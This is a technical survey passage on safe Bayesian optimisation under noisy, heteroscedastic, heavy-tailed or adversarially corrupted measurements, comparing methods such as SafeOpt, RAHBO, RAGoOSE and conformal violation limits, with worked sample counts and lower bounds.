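Papers on safe exploration often use terms like corruption and adversary for problems milder than adversarially corrupted measurements. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) uses "corrupted" to describe the constraint readings in earlier safe methods, meaning that the readings have noise of known size. *Safety by Design* (2026) limits the actual cost in every round and lets an adversary choose the outside conditions, but it assumes that the noise in the cost readings is sub-Gaussian.

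### Limiting the rate of violations

Some applications can tolerate a few unsafe trials. For these, *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) gives a method that guarantees at most a chosen fraction r of the trials are unsafe. The method uses online conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of a model's error intervals according to how often its past decisions were wrong.

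The algorithm keeps a counter that rises after each unsafe trial and falls slightly after each safe one. The confidence multiplier rises with the counter and becomes infinite once the counter reaches 1, leaving only the starting safe set available. If the safety readings are exact, this keeps the number of unsafe trials within rT for any function f. The guarantee requires the starting settings to be safe, but it doesn't require a norm bound or a correct kernel.

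Noisy readings can make an unsafe trial look safe, so Zhang and colleagues count a trial as safe only if its reading exceeds the threshold by a margin ω. They choose ω so that each error is at least ω with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T). With probability at least 1 − δ, no unsafe trial among the T trials passes as safe. This guarantee requires that errors are independent across trials and that the probability of large positive errors has a known upper bound. The noise need not be sub-Gaussian or have mean zero.

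The margin depends on what the user knows about the noise. For 25 trials and δ = 0.1, it is 0.26 for normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 and 0.62 for the Student's t noise of the running example. If the user knows only that the noise has mean zero and variance 0.03, the margin is about 2.7. Since f never exceeds 1 in that example, almost every trial would count as unsafe with this margin, and exploration would stop. Even the margin for normal noise is too large for a starting setting with f = 0.2, because most readings at that setting would raise the counter.

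Zhang and colleagues also show how to estimate the chance of large measurement errors from recorded errors. But for these 25 trials, keeping the additional failure probability to 1% would require at least 130,000 recorded errors.

In a synthetic test without noise in the safety readings, Zhang and colleagues gave both their algorithm and SafeOpt a length scale three times too long. With r = 0.3, their algorithm stayed within the limit throughout the 50 trials, while SafeOpt exceeded it for much of the early part of the run. Their algorithm also reached 97.5% of the best achievable value, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt. In further tests with normal noise, their algorithm met its target at every noise level, while SafeOpt with the wrong length scale met it only when the noise variance was at least about 0.1. Because the noise was of the assumed kind, these tests show robustness to a wrong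 model of f rather than to unexpected noise.

An adversary can break the noise assumption by raising the reading of an unsafe trial above the margin. Each corrupted reading can hide at most one violation, so with T_c corrupted readings the violation rate is at most r + T_c/T, still with probability at least 1 − δ. If the adversary instead has a total corruption budget C, the user can increase the margin from ω to ω + a. Hiding a violation then uses more than a of the budget, so the rate is below r + C/(aT). With a = 0.1, for example, a budget of 1 can hide at most nine unsafe trials, however long the run lasts. Zhang and colleagues don't state these two bounds, but the bounds follow from the way the algorithm counts violations, and they hold without T_c or C as inputs to the algorithm.

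## Noise that is larger at some settings than at others

Noise that is larger at some settings than at others can mislead an algorithm even without an adversary. Statisticians call such noise heteroscedastic. The error of a reading at x is sub-Gaussian with a scale R(x) that depends on x, instead of a single scale R. For example, a controller close to instability amplifies small disturbances, so its score varies more between trials than that of a well-damped one. The readings near the safety boundary may then be the least reliable, and those readings also determine how far the safe set grows.

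The standard interval uses the same R at every setting. Suppose the starting safe set contains two settings, so far apart that a reading at one gives no information about the other. The noise is normal at both, with standard deviation 0.1 at the first and 0.5 at the second, which lies near the boundary. As before, B = 1, δ = 0.01 and λ = R². The table shows how many readings it takes for the formula's half-width to reach 0.2 at both settings.

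| Noise scale in the formula | Quiet setting | Noisy setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at both | 208 | 208 |
| 0.15 at both | 19 | 19 |
| 0.1 at the quiet one, 0.5 at the noisy one | 9 | 208 |

The worst-case scale is valid but wastes about 200 readings at the quiet setting. An engineer who estimated a single R from scattered trials might well get 0.15, the root-mean-square noise over a region where 95% of settings are quiet and 5% are noisy. This value makes the interval at the noisy setting too narrow. The average of 19 readings there has a standard deviation of 0.115, so it misses the true value by more than 0.2 about 8% of the time at that step alone, whereas the formula is meant to limit the chance of any such miss to 1% over the whole run.

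### Weighting each reading by its noise

The last row of the table uses a bound from Kirschner and Krause (2018), in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise*. They replace the common regularisation λI by a diagonal matrix Λ_t that holds the noise variance of each reading, R(x_1)², …, R(x_t)². The model becomes

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + Λ_t)⁻¹ y

σ_t²(x) = k(x,x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + Λ_t)⁻¹ k_t(x),

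and with probability at least 1 − δ the interval μ_t(x) ± β_t σ_t(x) contains f(x) at every setting and every step, where

β_t = B + √( ln det(I + Λ_t⁻¹K_t) − 2 ln δ ).

(They also allow a common factor in front of all the variances, which is set to 1 here.) Each reading's weight is inversely proportional to its noise variance, so 25 readings with standard deviation 0.5 carry as much weight as one with standard deviation 0.1. If R(x) is the same everywhere, the formula reduces to the standard one with λ = R².

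The only step in the proof is to divide each reading y_i by R(x_i), which gives a measurement of f(x_i)/R(x_i) whose error has scale 1. The sub-Gaussian theorem with R = 1 applies to these rescaled measurements, and regression on them gives the same estimate as the weighted regression. This is valid even when the algorithm chooses its settings as it goes, because R(x_i) is fixed once x_i is chosen, before the error arises. SafeOpt can therefore use the weighted interval and keep its guarantee.

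Λ_t includes only settings already measured, so SafeOpt can certify an untried neighbour before the noise level there is known. It needs R at the new setting only when it uses a reading from it. Overestimating R widens the interval but keeps it valid.

Weighting corrects the estimate but not the choice of the next measurement. Kirschner and Krause give an example in which every setting has a quiet and a noisy copy with the same value of f. The usual upper-confidence rule does not favor the quiet copy, because it uses only the current interval. SafeOpt has the same problem when it measures wherever the interval is widest. In the two-setting example, the information from a first reading, measured by ln(1 + σ²/R²), is 4.6 at the quiet setting and 1.6 at the noisy one.

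Their remedy chooses settings by the ratio of squared regret to information gained. In a test with a linear function of three features, 30 settings and noise scales between 0.1 and 1, one version had lower regret than the upper-confidence rule, even when that rule used weighted regression. The test had no safety limit, and the algorithm was given R(x).

### Estimating the variance from repeats

Experimenters rarely know R(x). Tokmak and colleagues replace it with errors simulated at each setting, which requires a noise model. Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization*, instead learn it from the experiment. Their algorithm, RAHBO, works as follows:

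1. It takes r readings at the chosen setting and computes their mean and sample variance.
2. It fits a second Gaussian process to the sample variances, which gives an upper and a lower confidence bound on R²(x) at every setting.
3. It enters the upper bound, capped at a known maximum and divided by r, into Λ_t, and fits f to the batch means.

The user must still supply the largest possible R and a norm bound for the variance function R²(x), as well as B for f, in advance. The squared scale R²(x) must also equal the actual variance, as it does for normal noise. Where the algorithm has few data, the cap applies and the method assumes the worst case.

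The theorem also assumes that the error of each sample variance is sub-Gaussian with a known scale. Normal noise violates this assumption because its sample variance follows a scaled chi-squared distribution, which is only sub-exponential. At a single setting this does little harm to safety, because the dangerous error is an underestimate of the variance and the lower tail of a chi-squared distribution is light. But a regression across settings can have negative weights, so an overestimate at one setting may lower the estimate at another.

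RAHBO recomputes the variance bounds of all past readings after each batch, so the weight of an old reading depends on later noise. The rescaling proof does not directly cover such weights, because it requires a divisor fixed before the error arises. Using the variance bound from just before each batch, and leaving it unchanged afterwards, would repair the argument, but the bounds would be wide early in the run.

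Small batches of readings give a poor estimate of the variance. With ten normally distributed readings, the sample standard deviation must be multiplied by 2.1 to give an upper bound on the true standard deviation with 99% confidence, and by 6.3 for a failure probability of one in a million. With thirty readings, the one-in-a-million factor is 2.2, but a tuning run of 30 flights would allow only three batches of ten. Rare large errors can make even these factors too small, just as they make an early estimate of the moment bound v unreliable.

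Makarova and colleagues designed RAHBO for optimisation without a safety limit. It maximises f minus a multiple of the noise variance, so it ranks a reliable setting above an erratic one with the same average. In one test they tuned four parameters of a simulated Swiss X-ray free-electron laser, where the simulator was a neural network trained on real measurements. Over 15 runs of 200 rounds, RAHBO reported settings with much lower variance than the standard method and only slightly lower pulse energy. The confidence intervals in these runs used a fixed multiplier of 2, so the runs do not test the theoretical intervals. *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL* (2026) builds on RAHBO and replaces the fixed r with adaptive resampling, again with a bound on regret.

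### Confidence sets that adapt without repeats

The algorithm's own prediction errors also indicate how large the noise is, because the model can predict each new reading well from the earlier ones only if the noise is small. Jun and Kim (2024), in *Noise-Adaptive Confidence Sets for Linear Bandits and Application to Bayesian Optimization*, use the accumulated squared prediction errors in the width of the confidence set, replacing the worst-case value in the usual proof. Both of their methods assume that f is a linear function of d known features and that the user knows a norm bound.

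The first method, LOSAN, is for sub-Gaussian noise. The user supplies a noise scale R, which may be much larger than the true scale R_0. Up to logarithmic factors, the standard confidence width grows as R√d and LOSAN's grows as √(d·R_0² + R²). Because LOSAN's width still depends on R, it is smaller by at most a factor of about √d, however small R_0 is. LOSAN adapts to a single noise level for the whole run, not to differences between settings.

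The second method, LOFAV, adapts to the variance of each reading, even when that variance depends on the chosen setting, but it requires a hard bound E on every error. In a test with two features and a noise variance of 0.1, its upper bound on a true value of 1 was 1.01 after 500,000 readings. The standard sub-Gaussian set gave 1.05, and an earlier variance-adaptive set gave 7.66. LOFAV's constants are too large for short runs, so Jun and Kim add confidence sets like the first method's to make it practical.

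| Method | What it learns about the noise | What the user must know about the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Kirschner and Krause | Nothing | R(x), or an upper bound, at every measured setting |
| Makarova and colleagues | R²(x), from repeats | The largest R, a norm bound for R²(x), and the error scale of the sample variances |
| Jun and Kim, LOSAN | The overall noise level | An upper bound on R |
| Jun and Kim, LOFAV | The variance of each reading | A hard bound E |

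Both sets remain valid when earlier readings decide the settings, so they are candidates for safe exploration. For kernels, however, Jun and Kim approximate f with 128 random features, and a safety certificate would have to account for the error this introduces. Their optimisation tests had no safety limit, and the algorithms received a noise bound 100 times too large. Over 50 rounds, both methods did better than the standard linear method on four benchmark functions, but no method dominated on a set of neural-network design tasks.

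*Generalized Kernelized Bandits* gives a bound that weights readings by their variance and works directly with kernels, so it doesn't need the feature approximation. The proof extends a classical inequality so that the limit on the total variance can depend on past data instead of being fixed beforehand.

### When the outcome itself varies

All the bounds so far concern f(x), the average reading at x. This is the right quantity to bound if the noise comes from the instrument. When a thermometer reads two degrees too high, the reactor itself is no hotter, so a certificate for f covers the reactor's actual temperature.

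A different kind of noise arises when the outcome itself changes from trial to trial. In the quadrotor experiment, a low score usually meant that the vehicle had really flown badly. When outcomes vary like this, a setting can be safe on average and still produce unsafe events. With a threshold of h = 0, a mean of f(x) = 0.2 and normally distributed outcomes, 2.3% of outcomes fall below the threshold if the standard deviation is 0.1, and 34% if it is 0.5. More measurements make the estimate of f more accurate but do not reduce these percentages.

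A suitable constraint then limits the probability of a bad outcome. To keep that probability at or below 1% per trial, f(x) must exceed h by a margin that depends on the spread of the noise and on what the user knows about its distribution.

| Known about the variation | Margin | Standard deviation or scale 0.1 | Standard deviation or scale 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 standard deviations | 0.23 | 1.16 |
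| Sub-Gaussian with scale R | 3.03 R | 0.30 | 1.52 |
| Finite variance | 9.95 standard deviations | 0.99 | 4.97 |

In the running example, f never exceeds 1, so no setting with a spread of 0.5 can meet the 1% limit. Even if each trial has exactly a 1% chance of an unsafe event, 30 independent trials have a 26% chance of at least one. If every outcome lies within a known distance E(x) of f(x), requiring f(x) ≥ h + E(x) rules out unsafe events.

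Limiting the probability of unsafe outcomes does not limit how bad they are. The earlier example, with readings of 0.4 in 99% of cases and −29.6 in 1%, satisfies the 1% limit exactly, even though one trial in a hundred is catastrophic if these readings are real outcomes. A constraint on the conditional value at risk, the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, would reject the setting because that average is −29.6.

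Outcome variation also means the algorithm must assume more in advance. To certify an untried setting x′ under a probability limit, it needs a lower bound on f(x′) and an upper bound on the spread at x′. It has no repeated measurements there, so it must extrapolate the spread from measured settings by assuming how fast the spread can change. Suppose the variance reaches 0.25 somewhere, so that its norm bound cannot be below 0.25. Suppose also that the variance is exactly 0.01 at a measured neighbour whose kernel similarity to x′ is 0.9. Even a norm bound of 0.25 allows a variance of 0.12 at x′, or a standard deviation of 0.34. Under normal variation, the required margin rises from 0.23 at the neighbour to 0.80 at x′. An estimated variance can support a certificate in advance, but the certificate is only as reliable as the assumed norm bound, and few users have grounds for choosing one.

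The variance across repeated trials is the sum of instrument variance and outcome variance. Using this sum in a probability limit is cautious because it overstates the outcome variance. Recording the same trial with two independent instruments would help separate the two variances.

### Risk-averse controller tuning

*Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning* (König, Ozols and colleagues, 2023) combines RAHBO with GoOSE, a safe exploration method that gathers only the safety information it needs to reach a promising setting. The resulting algorithm, RAGoOSE, fits separate Gaussian processes to the cost, the variance of its noise and the safety measure. It minimises the cost plus a multiple of that variance among settings whose safety measure stays within a limit.

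The method is risk-averse only about the cost. König and colleagues constrain the average of the safety measure and model its noise as normal with constant variance, and they leave variance in the safety measurements to future work. A setting with erratic safety readings therefore gets the same confidence interval as one with steady readings. They also fixed the confidence multiplier at 3 throughout.

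In a synthetic test, each method ran 30 times for 200 iterations, with ten cost evaluations per iteration. An observed safety value above the limit counted as a violation. The violation rates were 0.03% for RAGoOSE, 0.07% for GoOSE and 7.90% for a constrained optimiser without a safe set. If these are shares of the 6,000 iterations, RAGoOSE had two violations and GoOSE had four, too few to distinguish the two methods. The variance at RAGoOSE's final setting was 41% lower than with GoOSE and 31% lower than with the constrained optimiser.

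König and colleagues then tuned four controller parameters on a real precision axis of a type used in semiconductor production. After 100 iterations, the average tracking error was 2.54 nanometres, compared with 4.99 for the manufacturer's automatic tuning, and they observed no violations. Removing the penalty on variance gave almost the same result (2.46 nanometres), because the best settings on this machine were also the least noisy. The automatic tuning had the lowest cost variance of the three. Estimating the variance took ten times as many evaluations, and each iteration lasted 32 seconds instead of 1.6.

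### Robots that may not arrive where they aim

In robot navigation, the setting is the robot's position, and a skid can make a safe choice unsafe. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) treats this case. The danger at each position is fixed but unknown, and the robot learns it with a Gaussian process. The end point of each move is random, and the method assumes that the user knows its distribution.

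On a grid, the algorithm admits a position only if it passes three tests. The upper bound on the position's danger must be below the limit. The robot must be able to return from there to the earlier safe set, whatever skids occur on the way. The robot must also be able to reach the position through moves whose possible end points all pass the first two tests. Because the distribution is known, the algorithm can check a move before the robot makes it.

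When positions are continuous, a move can end at infinitely many points. For this case, Shinde and colleagues assume that moves are normally distributed and compute the mean and variance of the danger over the distribution of end points. A move is acceptable if the mean plus β standard deviations is below the limit. This resembles a limit on a quantile, but it treats the danger values as normally distributed, which they generally are not. The continuous version also no longer guarantees a way back.

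The baseline in the simulations was GoOSE, modified to check the intended next position but not the others the robot might reach.

| Simulation | Runs per method | Violations, baseline | Violations, new method | Goal reached, baseline | Goal reached, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 80 | 65% | 0% | 35% | 100% |
| Continuous | 425 | 49.8% | 6.8% | 41.8% | 70.4% |
| Pushing objects | 55 | 50.9% | 0% or 3.6% | 36.4% | 76.4% or 81.8% |

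On the grid, the robot made the intended move only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. There were no violations in 80 runs, which is strong evidence against the baseline, though the true rate could still be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence. Shinde and colleagues attribute the failures in the continuous case mainly to poorly chosen model parameters. A variant that lowers β by 1% whenever the robot gets stuck, down to a minimum of 1.45, reached the goal in 88.5% of runs and had violations in 9.9%.

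In the third simulation, a robot arm had to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping any beyond 18 degrees. The true distribution of movements was unknown, so the experimenters chose a variance. Raising it from 0.000175 to 0.0002 reduced violations of the limit from 3.6% of runs to none, but the arm reached the goal less often. They also tested the method on a real arm, using two arrangements of crisp cans weighted with rocks and foam. The arm reached the far side both times without tipping a can too far, while an arm that went straight for the goal knocked cans over.

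## What each kind of noise costs in safe-set growth

Suppose the safety function at one setting is 0.5 above the threshold, the noise has standard deviation 1, and a certificate may be wrong with probability at most 0.001. The experimenter fixes the number of repeats, n, in advance. The error bound below the estimate must be at most 0.5.

The table gives the smallest n for this failure probability and for one in a million. These counts are calculated from the error bounds described earlier and do not appear in the papers.

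| Noise and method | δ = 0.001 | δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian with scale 1, plain average | 56 | 111 |
| The same, with corruption budget C = 10 | 91 | 148 |
| Finite variance, median of means | 896 | 1,776 |
| Finite variance, plain average with Chebyshev's inequality | 4,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Finite variance, truncated readings | 150,000 | 510,000 |
| Bounded by E, otherwise arbitrary | Possibly no number, if E is above 0.25 | The same |

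The sub-Gaussian count is 2 ln(1/δ)/0.5², and the Chebyshev count is 1/(δ · 0.5²). Median of means uses 56 groups of 16 readings. An exact binomial calculation reduces the number of groups to 33 and the total to 528 readings, so part of the gap to the first row comes from loose constants.

The truncation row uses the one-setting bound of Teutsch and colleagues and assumes that the mean square of a reading is at most 1.25. Truncation needs fewer readings than the plain Chebyshev interval only when δ is below about 10⁻⁵. Its count also grows fastest as the margin shrinks. Halving the margin multiplies its count by 16 and the other finite-variance counts by four.

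A corruption budget C adds C/n to the error of an average of n readings. For a margin Δ, this requires between C/Δ and 2C/Δ extra readings, or two to four per unit of budget here. An algorithm that instead adds C/√λ to its confidence multiplier allows for an error of C/√n, which raises the number of readings needed at C = 10 from 91 to 753.

The last row reflects the certain lower bound under arbitrary bounded noise, which can stay 2E below the true value however often the experimenter repeats the measurement. Under more favourable noise, a few dozen readings can be enough for certainty. With uniform errors of standard deviation 1 and a known bound of 1.73, the largest of 45 readings certifies the setting with probability 99.9%.

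An experimenter would want more readings than the table lists, because an estimate slightly below the true value already prevents certification. Under normal noise, the sub-Gaussian average of 56 readings allows certification only about half the time. For certification to succeed with probability 99.9% as well, the error bound has to be half as large, which takes 222 readings for the sub-Gaussian average, 3,584 for median of means and 16,000 for Chebyshev.

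### SafeOpt's exploration time

Safe exploration repeats this task across many settings, and a measurement at one setting also says something about its neighbours. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that SafeOpt finds a setting within ε of the best reachable one once

t ≥ (8/ln(1 + 1/λ)) · β_t² · γ_t · (N + 1)/ε².

Here N is the number of settings the algorithm could eventually certify given exact values of the safety function on its current safe set. Both β_t and γ_t grow with t, so the condition can be met only if their combined growth is slower than t. With several safety functions, the information gain must include the readings of all of them.

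The proof adds up the squared widths of the intervals at the measured settings. Each width is 2β_tσ_t, and the information gain limits the sum of σ_t², so the squared widths total at most 8β_t²γ_t/ln(1 + 1/λ). While the safe set stays the same, the algorithm keeps measuring the candidate with the widest interval. Eventually every candidate's interval is narrower than ε, and then either the safe set grows or exploration is complete. The set can grow at most N times, and the bound includes a full waiting period for each expansion.

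That allowance is very generous. With R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, B = 1, δ = 0.01, ε = 0.1, N = 100 and γ_t held at 20, the multiplier is about 8 and the condition requires 22 million measurements.

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) avoids the factor N by measuring only where the uncertainty is at least ε. Each such measurement uses up at least ε² of the total, so there are at most 8β_t²γ_t/(ε² ln(1 + 1/λ)) of them. The same counting works for SafeOpt, with at most one extra measurement each time the safe set grows, and reduces its bound from 22 million to about 220,000. The bound of Prajapat and colleagues for learning a vehicle's dynamics has no factor N either.

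On a small grid, counting the readings at each setting is even simpler and gives a tighter bound on the total. After n readings at one setting, the interval there is at most 2β_t√(λ/n) wide. In the example, the width falls below 0.1 after about 257 readings, so 100 settings need at most about 26,000 in total.

### Inserting the multipliers

The next table compares the methods when γ_t is nearly constant, as it roughly is for the squared exponential kernel. The last column applies the count per setting to the same example, using the running example's Student's t noise, with variance 0.03, for the finite-variance methods. The orders and totals are again calculations, not published results.

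| Method | Growth of β_t | Order of t | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | None | 1/ε² | 26,000 |
| Sub-Gaussian, with C = 1 | None | 1/ε² | 130,000 |
| Finite variance, no truncation, planned run length | None | 1/(δε²) | 4.9 million |
| Truncated readings, α = 1 | t^(1/4) | 1/ε⁴ | Over 10¹⁴ |
| Truncated readings, α = 1/2 | t^(1/3) | 1/ε⁶ | |
| Truncated weighted readings, α = 1 | None | 1/ε² | 600 million, if valid |
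| Truncated weighted readings, α = 1/2 | t^(1/6) | 1/ε³ | |

For truncated readings with α = 1, β_t² grows as √t. The condition becomes √t ≥ constant/ε², so t must grow as 1/ε⁴. Halving ε therefore takes 16 times as many measurements, compared with four times under sub-Gaussian noise.

The weighted version of Chowdhury and Gopalan would restore the sub-Gaussian rate if someone closed the proof gaps described earlier, but its constants would still be large. At δ = 0.01, the simple finite-variance multiplier from the supermartingale argument has the same rate in ε and needs less than a hundredth as many measurements. That advantage disappears for very small δ, because the number of measurements the simple multiplier needs is proportional to 1/δ.

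Median of means also keeps the 1/ε² rate for finite variance if the algorithm freezes its safe set during each phase. But each phase fits only its own data, so the waiting period may restart every time the set grows. If it does, the factor N comes from discarding data and not just from a loose step in the proof.

Truncation slows safe-set growth even more when the kernel is rougher. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2 in two dimensions, γ_t grows as about t^(2/7), so β_t²γ_t grows as t^(4/7) under sub-Gaussian noise and as t^(15/14) with truncated readings. As long as γ_t grows at that rate, waiting longer never satisfies the condition for truncation. On a finite grid, γ_t eventually slows to logarithmic growth, but the time needed to satisfy the condition then depends heavily on the number of settings.

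The Chebyshev bound on a grid stays too wide even if the user fixes the run length T in advance. Its factor is then √(TZ/δ) for Z settings, so the half-width after T readings at one setting is s√(Z/δ), which does not depend on T. With s = 0.1, Z = 100 and δ = 0.01, the half-width is 10. Checking the bound only at the end of a few phases avoids most of this extra width.

### When noise bounds come from samples

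The multiplier of Tokmak and colleagues grows with the norm of all the simulated noise bounds so far. If none of the bounds falls below some positive number e, then β_t² is at least ρ_t e² t/λ, where the eigenvalue ρ_t is close to 1 for small λ. In the exploration-time condition, t now appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

e ≤ ε · √( λ ln(1 + 1/λ) / (8 ρ_t γ_t (N + 1)) ).

The condition can be met only if the noise is small enough to satisfy this inequality. With λ = 0.01, γ_t = 20 and N = 100, e must be below 0.0017ε. Removing the unnecessary factor N + 1 raises this limit to about 0.017ε.

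Tokmak and colleagues remark that finishing in finite time requires β_t to grow no faster than √t. They do not prove that β_t stays within this limit, and they note that under some noise models it would not. In their simulation of a Franka robot arm, β_t stayed within the limit, and they concluded that the finishing time was finite. Growth proportional to √t does not guarantee this, because whether the inequality can hold depends on the constant in front of √t. Growth slower than √(t/γ_t) would be enough.

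The problem is in the intervals themselves as well as in the proof. When k(x,x) = 1, σ_t²(x) is at least λ/(λ + t) after t measurements, wherever they are taken. The half-width β_t σ_t(x) is therefore never much below the root-mean-square of the sampled bounds. If the measurements are spread evenly over N unrelated settings, the half-width is about √N times larger.

In the Franka simulation, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, so typical sampled bounds were about 0.03 and each interval was at least about 0.06 wide. The algorithm was set to stop at a width of 0.001. Intersecting intervals from different steps can narrow them, but is unlikely to do so by the factor of 60 needed to reach that width. The arm's controller still improved during the 200 iterations, because the algorithm can find a better setting without reaching the stopping threshold. With the Student's t noise of the running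 example, the half-width at a single setting would be about 1 after 200 readings, as large as the largest possible value of f.

### How a safe set stops growing

A valid lower bound is never further below f(x) than the interval's full width. Under SafeOpt's drop rule, a neighbour x′ is therefore certain to enter once the width at x is below the spare margin left after the largest possible drop,

f(x) − h − D(x, x′).

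Near the edge of the safe region, f(x) approaches h, so the margin between them shrinks with each expansion. The safe set stops growing when the intervals at every boundary setting are too wide for the remaining margins.

Suppose f − h falls from 1 to 0 along a line and can drop by up to 0.05 between neighbouring settings. If the width never goes below 0.2, the safe set is guaranteed to expand only from settings where f is at least 0.25 above the threshold, so it may miss the last fifth of the safe region. The loss can be much greater if f dips to 0.15 above the threshold before rising to its maximum, because the algorithm may never cross the dip and would then miss everything beyond it.

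Noise only delays the safe set's expansion if the confidence interval keeps narrowing. The interval does so under sub-Gaussian noise, truncation and a known corruption budget if γ_t grows slowly enough, although the delay under truncation may be longer than any experiment. The safe set can stop growing permanently if the interval's width levels off above zero.

In Teutsch and colleagues' test with chi-squared noise, the total area covered by the intervals grew with more data under the Chebyshev bound and the 2019 truncation bound, but levelled off under their own truncation bound. Only the sub-exponential bound kept certifying inputs, and its intervals covered less than a hundredth of the area covered by those from the 2019 bound.

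A safe set can also stall before its first expansion. In their comparison with LoSBO, Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt with a fixed multiplier and with too small a norm bound. The table compares these runs with the two choices given earlier. The half-widths are calculated from their settings, and the other columns are their results.

| Choice | Half-width after one reading | Runs that did not start | Runs with an unsafe trial | The same, worst function |
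|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier of 2 | 0.20 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% |
| Norm bound 2.5 | 0.29 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% |
| Norm bound 10, the correct value | 1.03 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% |
| Norm bound 20 | 2.03 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% |

A starting setting could be as little as 0.02 above the threshold. With the correct norm bound, the half-width is still 0.23 even if the algorithm takes all 20 measurements of a run at one setting. Most runs do start when the norm bound is too small, but then the guarantee no longer holds. Since most of the width comes from the norm bound, a better noise bound would not restart a stalled run.

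### Proved cost and cost in practice

The quadrotor needed 30 flights, far fewer than any of the worst-case totals above. Part of the gap comes from its fixed multiplier of 2, which reduces the count per setting in the example from 257 to 16 but does not preserve the guarantee. Much of the rest comes from the smoothness of f, since measuring a few settings may determine f well at all the others.

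An experimenter seldom needs the whole safe region. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) expands the safe region, then optimises within it, with a separate bound on the measurements for each stage. Prajapat and colleagues compared a two-stage method of this kind with one that explores only as far as the task requires. The two-stage method explored for 500 time steps in their drone simulation and 1,000 in their car-racing simulation before it began to optimise. Across ten random seeds, the task-driven method had about a tenth of the cumulative regret in both simulations.

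It is still unclear how much heavy tails slow exploration in practice. Chowdhury and Gopalan's tests had no safe set, and Tokmak and colleagues' heavy-tailed test used a mismatched noise scale, so it doesn't allow a fair comparison of expansion rates. A useful test would give each method the correct variance, keep B and the kernel fixed, and record the size of the safe set and the violations.

### What no safe algorithm can avoid

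All these figures are upper bounds, and a better algorithm might improve on some of them. For one setting with normal noise, the best possible statistical test gives the minimum number of readings. When the number is fixed in advance, it takes at least 39 readings to certify a margin of 0.5 half the time while wrongly certifying a setting at the threshold with probability at most 0.001. The sub-Gaussian bound requires 56, only 17 more than the minimum.

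For a whole function, Prajapat and colleagues prove that reaching accuracy ε with sub-Gaussian noise of scale R takes at least of order

(R²/ε²) · (ln(B/ε))^(d/2)

measurements for the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions. Their algorithm's upper bound has the same factor 1/ε² and the power 2d on the logarithm. For Matérn kernels of smoothness ν, the lower bound is of order (R²/ε²) · (B/ε)^(d/ν), and the gap is larger. The comparison holds only for accuracies above the limit that the disturbances impose.

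This lower bound measures how hard learning is, because its proof treats an ordinary optimisation problem as a special case of learning the dynamics. The hard example contains no danger that would force the algorithm to explore in a particular order.

Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, isolate part of the cost of safety. They consider drugs whose effect and toxicity both rise in proportion to the dose. Drug i has effect θ_i and toxicity μ_i per unit of dose, and the task is to find the drug with the greatest effect at its highest safe dose. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, any method needs on average at least

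(2/3) · ln(1/(2.4δ)) · Σ (1 + θ_*²/μ_*² + θ_i²/μ_i²)/Δ_i²

measurements. The sum covers every drug except the best one, which the star marks, and Δ_i is the difference between the greatest safe effects of the best drug and drug i. The 1 in the numerator is the usual cost of comparing drugs, and the two ratios are the cost of locating their highest safe doses.

For two drugs with toxicity 1 per unit, effects 1 and 0.5, and a toxicity limit of 1, the formula gives a minimum of 37 measurements at δ = 0.001, or 17 without the safety terms. The true number may be higher, because the bound assumes that the method can use any truly safe dose from the start, whereas a real trial has to establish that each higher dose is safe before giving it. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues does this by repeatedly measuring the highest dose certified so far. It matches the bound up to logarithms, constants and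 terms that depend on the starting doses and the toxicity limit.

*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) runs into the same difficulty in linear problems. Its lower bound covers only the measurements needed to verify the best answer, and the paper notes that current proof techniques appear unable to account for the measurements needed to explore in a safe order.

Other lower bounds show how much a small initial safety margin can increase regret. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) proves that regret must grow as the inverse square of a term measuring the available safety margin. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) finds a lower-bound term proportional to √T/ρ, where ρ is the margin by which a safe strategy satisfies the constraints. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation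 Constraints* (2023) shows that even when some violations are allowed, keeping them sublinear can force regret of order √T on problems that would be easier without the constraint.

For heavy-tailed noise, the limits on estimating a mean and the regret bound of Chowdhury and Gopalan both suggest that the worst case requires at least on the order of ε^(−(1+α)/α) measurements, which is 1/ε² for finite variance and 1/ε³ for α = 1/2. Truncating raw readings requires the square of these numbers. The 1/ε⁴ rate for finite variance therefore comes from the method rather than from the heavy tails themselves. Like the bound for sub-Gaussian noise, neither limit includes the extra measurements needed to explore in a safe order.
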